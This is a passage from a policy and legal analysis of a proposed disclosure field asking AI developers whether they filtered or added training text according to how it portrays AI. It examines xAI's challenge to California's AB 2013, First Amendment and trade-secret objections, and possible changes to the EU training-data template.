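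Researchers' standards come closer. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes that every dataset carry a document recording why its makers created it and how they sampled and cleaned it. A datasheet for a collection of stories about obedient robots would almost have to mention the robots. But a developer that filtered a merged corpus might write one datasheet for the whole corpus and describe the filter in a line. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that Stanford researchers and others launched in 2023, gives developers credit for explaining how they chose their sources, curated and augmented their data, and filtered harmful content. These are the right activities to cover, but a developer could describe them all without saying whether it treated text about AI differently.

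Civil-society groups focused on other gaps in the European template, as did later proposals by Blankvoort and colleagues. The closest model for the draft field is the April 2024 version of AB 2013, although that version would have revealed added text better than removed text. The draft field would require much less information about each dataset and would treat additions and removals alike.

### What developers could object

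Developers would object first that the field exposes trade secrets. In its case against AB 2013, xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that developers spend heavily on finding good data, particularly from sources their rivals don't use, and that the law gives those rivals a "roadmap". On appeal, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors what to collect, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

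The draft field doesn't require developers to list sources, so most of this argument doesn't apply to it. A rival could still learn that a company thought it worthwhile to generate 100 billion tokens of stories about AI, and a company with a new method might lose something by revealing that. Anthropic evidently judged the loss acceptable when it published some of its prompts, but that doesn't prove it would be acceptable for every company.

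One compromise is to allow redaction, as SB 53, California's law on safety disclosures for the most advanced models, does for trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes this as a "safety valve". In the draft field, developers could redact the amount but leave the subject and direction visible. Redacting the direction too would remove most of the field's value. Confidential filing with a regulator would protect secrets better, but researchers and users would learn nothing.

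A harder objection is that nobody can define a text's stance on AI, since an essay may admire the technology and despise the companies. The draft avoids much of this problem because it has developers report the rule they applied rather than the text's true stance. A company that runs a classifier for "hostile to AI" has already defined "hostile", and one that has a model write about "AI systems that accept correction" has already specified in the prompt how AI should be portrayed.

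The definition is hard to apply when a developer's filtering rule is vague. A developer might have a model score web pages for quality and tell it to mark down "sensational claims about technology". This would disfavour both alarming and excited text about AI, and probably the alarming text more. The developer should quote or paraphrase the instruction so that readers can judge for themselves which kind of text it disfavours.

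Boilerplate is a more serious threat. A company could enter "safety-relevant subjects" in the first column and "high-quality treatment" in the third. The instructions could require ordinary names for subjects and reject general terms such as "safety" and "quality", but the European template makes a similar demand for domain names, and providers listed categories of website instead. A better field therefore wouldn't help much without a regulator willing to send forms back, though it would make evasion easier to prove. A company that removes criticism of AI may be telling the truth when it says "We filter for quality", but it would be giving a false answer if it said "no" to the draft's first question.

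Small developers could object to the cost, as large ones already do. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's complaint about AB 2013, which refers to "substantial compliance costs". The draft should cost little to answer, because a developer knows which rules it wrote. Tracing what other people did to a dataset before the developer downloaded it would be expensive, and a start-up that fine-tunes an open model on a public collection can't easily do it. The start-up should have to report only the rules that it applied or commissioned, and link to the collection's documentation for the rest. Including commissioned rules would stop a large company from paying a data firm to do the filtering and then disclaiming knowledge.

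The field would also miss selection that happens as a side effect of something else, such as Olmo's quality filter. Requiring developers to measure such effects for every subject would be absurd, but requiring it only for AI would single out one topic, which creates a legal problem in the United States.

But developers may choose a general filter for its side effects. Suppose a developer tries five general quality filters, trains a small model on each result and picks the filter whose model describes AI most favorably. None of the filters mentions AI, so the developer could truthfully answer "no" under the draft rule. To close this gap, the rule would need a further clause covering any general filter that the developer chose partly for its effect on a subject. Proving a breach would require internal records or a witness.

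### xAI's case against AB 2013

Whether an American state could ask such a question depends heavily on *xAI v. Bonta*. xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published a short disclosure, while arguing that full compliance would require more. In January it asked the federal district court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law during the case.

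Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-data law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) dates the order to Thursday 5 March, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported the decision on 4 March, so the earlier date must be right. xAI won only on standing, the question of whether it could sue. The company faced a credible threat because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

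xAI's property claim invoked the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property. Bernal accepted that datasets might be trade secrets, but found xAI's complaint too general to show that its own were. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they differed significantly in size from competitors' datasets, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

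That reasoning leaves room for a better-prepared claim against the draft field, which concerns how a developer cleans and supplements its data. A company could describe an unusual method to the court under seal and show how disclosing the method's existence would harm it. Timing would also matter. Sokhansanj notes that a taking depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information, and AB 2013 covers models released as far back as 2022. A legislature could weaken the claim by applying a new field only to models whose training began after the law passed.

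### Compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish information compels it to speak, so the First Amendment applies. The outcome depends largely on which of three tests a court uses. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the tests as follows.

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
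| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |

Bernal started from strict scrutiny because AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly. He then found that the law probably concerned commercial speech. Advertisements are the usual example, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has extended the category to some information about actual or potential transactions. Bernal reasoned that information about training data fits because it helps people choose between AI models.

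The judge chose the *Central Hudson* test over the more lenient *Zauderer* test. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he "might be inclined" to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

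xAI argued that consumers care how a model performs, and that technical details of its datasets help only competitors. Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suppose that no consumer could use the information. Yet he left open whether the litigation might show that high-level summaries have little value or that the law demands more than it needs to. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, but an injunction required a likelihood.

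xAI also claimed that California was trying to influence its models' opinions by targeting the data that goes into them. It quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" from the bill's legislative record. Bernal pointed out that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulates what models say. He added that some people might use the disclosures to avoid models with perceived political biases, and that consumers are entitled to do so.

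This passage supports the draft field because it treats slant in the data as something a buyer may legitimately want to know about. But Bernal was defending a law that doesn't require developers to disclose slant, so a legislature that added such a requirement could not rely on the same defence. Irwin, who wrote AB 2013, had expressed concern about bias in training data. Similar statements by the sponsors of a viewpoint question would give developers better evidence than a trade union's letter.

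### The vagueness claim

xAI's remaining claim was that AB 2013 is too vague to obey. It objected that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", doesn't say how much detail a high-level summary needs, and leaves its list of subjects open. Bernal observed that the company used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. He thought that the twelve listed items made the summary's content clear enough, even though the list isn't exhaustive. He postponed other questions, including whether "training" and "development" data differ, until the parties had produced more evidence.

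The words "subject", "opinions" and "conduct" in the draft field would invite the same attack. The field would be easier to defend if it came with examples and covered only rules a developer had deliberately adopted, since a company knows what it set its filters to do. By contrast, developers would have to guess what to disclose under a demand for anything "relevant to the portrayal of AI".

### The appeal

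xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The company wants strict scrutiny. California replied in July that the summaries are factual product disclosures and deserve a more lenient test. It also argued that they help people compare systems and work out where a model's biases or limitations might come from.

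Several organisations filed briefs in support of the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The comparison works well for data sources but less well for the draft field, because a label doesn't list what the manufacturer threw away. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the institute's brief, which argues for a relaxed standard for laws that help accurate product information reach the public.

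Three judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Popular AI reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his own court.

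The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so neither result would settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional. The court's reasoning could matter more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The draft field would have almost no chance of being upheld under such a ruling. If the court instead applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to AB 2013, the main dispute over the field would be whether its answers are "uncontroversial".

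### Would a question about viewpoint fare worse?

The most worrying precedent is the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* on AB 587, a California law that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies. X Corp., which owns the social network X, argued that the state required these disclosures as part of a "concerted effort" to limit speech it disliked, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Bonta Has Already Threatened X Under New AB-587 Law* (2024).

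The district court had upheld AB 587 under *Zauderer*. The appeals court decided that the reports the law required were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the judges suggested that a state could make companies disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. But AB 587 also made companies address contested topics the state had chosen, including hate speech, racism and misinformation.

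Like AB 587, a question about text that is "hostile to AI" would have the state choose a disputed subject, ask how a company treats one side of it and publish the answer. The company might have to announce that it had removed warnings about its own industry. Developers would probably also cite *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated some platforms' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. xAI already cites it against AB 2013. Choosing training text is less like publishing than arranging a news feed is, because users never see the selection, but a developer could argue that the selection shapes what the model expresses.

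But the draft differs from AB 587, which made companies explain how their policies dealt with the state's categories. The draft asks developers to report rules they already have, in their own words. That is closer to the disclosure of existing policies that the judges in *X Corp.* seemed willing to accept. A developer without such a rule answers "no" and doesn't have to say what it thinks about AI. The disclosure is also more closely tied to a commercial transaction than a report on how a platform treats its users' posts, because it describes how a company made a product it sells.

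The wording could therefore decide the case. A company can't answer "Does your training data give a biased picture of AI?" without adopting some view of what a fair picture would be. The question "Did you remove text because of the opinions it expresses, and which opinions?" requires a factual answer. Sokhansanj and Arnold recommend the same approach for AI disclosure laws in general, which is to ask for facts, connect them to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue.

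Even a factual question may not count as uncontroversial. The Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule that made shops tell customers about radiation guidelines for mobile phones, but courts struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. The draft field doesn't require a developer to endorse either side of the debate about AI. People can agree that a filter removed 10 billion tokens and still disagree about whether those texts were right. Still, Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that undercut a company's own message, and disclosing that it removed criticism of AI would undercut a developer's message.

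A general question about selection by content would therefore have a reasonable chance of counting as commercial speech, and a better chance than a question about AI alone. If a court followed Bernal, the general question would still have to pass *Central Hudson*, and the state would need evidence that the answers matter to users, because consumer curiosity alone is usually not enough. Tice and colleagues' experiment would help the state, though OpenAI's weaker results with larger models would help the developers. The state's best evidence might come from the companies, since a developer that spends money on favourable stories presumably expects them to change its product.

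California's legislature could also make two smaller changes that don't mention viewpoint. It could require developers to state the purpose of synthetic data, which AB 2013 now leaves optional, and to name the main criteria for the modifications they report under item 9. Developers could answer vaguely, but honest answers would reveal a good deal, and the changes would raise fewer constitutional objections than a new field would.

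### Could Washington override California?

President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. AB 2013 is an obvious candidate, given xAI's claims. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration would need to persuade a court or Congress.

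Congress has more power and could pass a federal disclosure law, such as the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, that either replaces the state laws or leaves them in place. A federal law that replaced AB 2013 and required developers to disclose only their data sources would end California's requirement that they state the purpose of any modifications to the data. A federal law would also face the same First Amendment tests as the state laws.

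### Revising the European template

The European Commission could probably add the draft field without new legislation, because Article 53(1)(d) leaves the template to the AI Office and doesn't list the questions. The Commission has already used this freedom to ask about illegal content, and the January 2025 draft would have gone further.

Providers could object, with some force, that the article covers "content used for training" and that text they deleted was never used. But the objection doesn't apply to text they added, repeated or rewrote, which makes up most of what the experiments suggest matters. Even for deletions, the existing template already includes a question about how providers selected parts of large public datasets.

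The Commission would also have to revisit its balance between disclosure and trade secrets, though the draft doesn't require a precise method or an exact mix. The field is only weakly linked to legal rights. But the summary's intended readers include companies that build products on a model, and they have a practical reason to know about synthetic stories in its training data, because their own fine-tuning might undo the stories' effect.

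If the Commission fined a provider for leaving the field blank, the provider could ask the EU's courts to decide whether the template had gone beyond the Act. That risk would grow with the amount of detail the template required. The Act's recitals don't call for technical detail, so a duty to publish exact mixing ratios or samples of every synthetic collection would be safer in amended legislation.

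The Commission could start with section 2.5 of the template, whose introduction already mentions model alignment as one use of synthetic data. It could ask providers to tick the uses that apply and name the main subjects of the generated text. The answers would not show what text providers had deleted, but they would distinguish stories about obedient robots from algebra problems.
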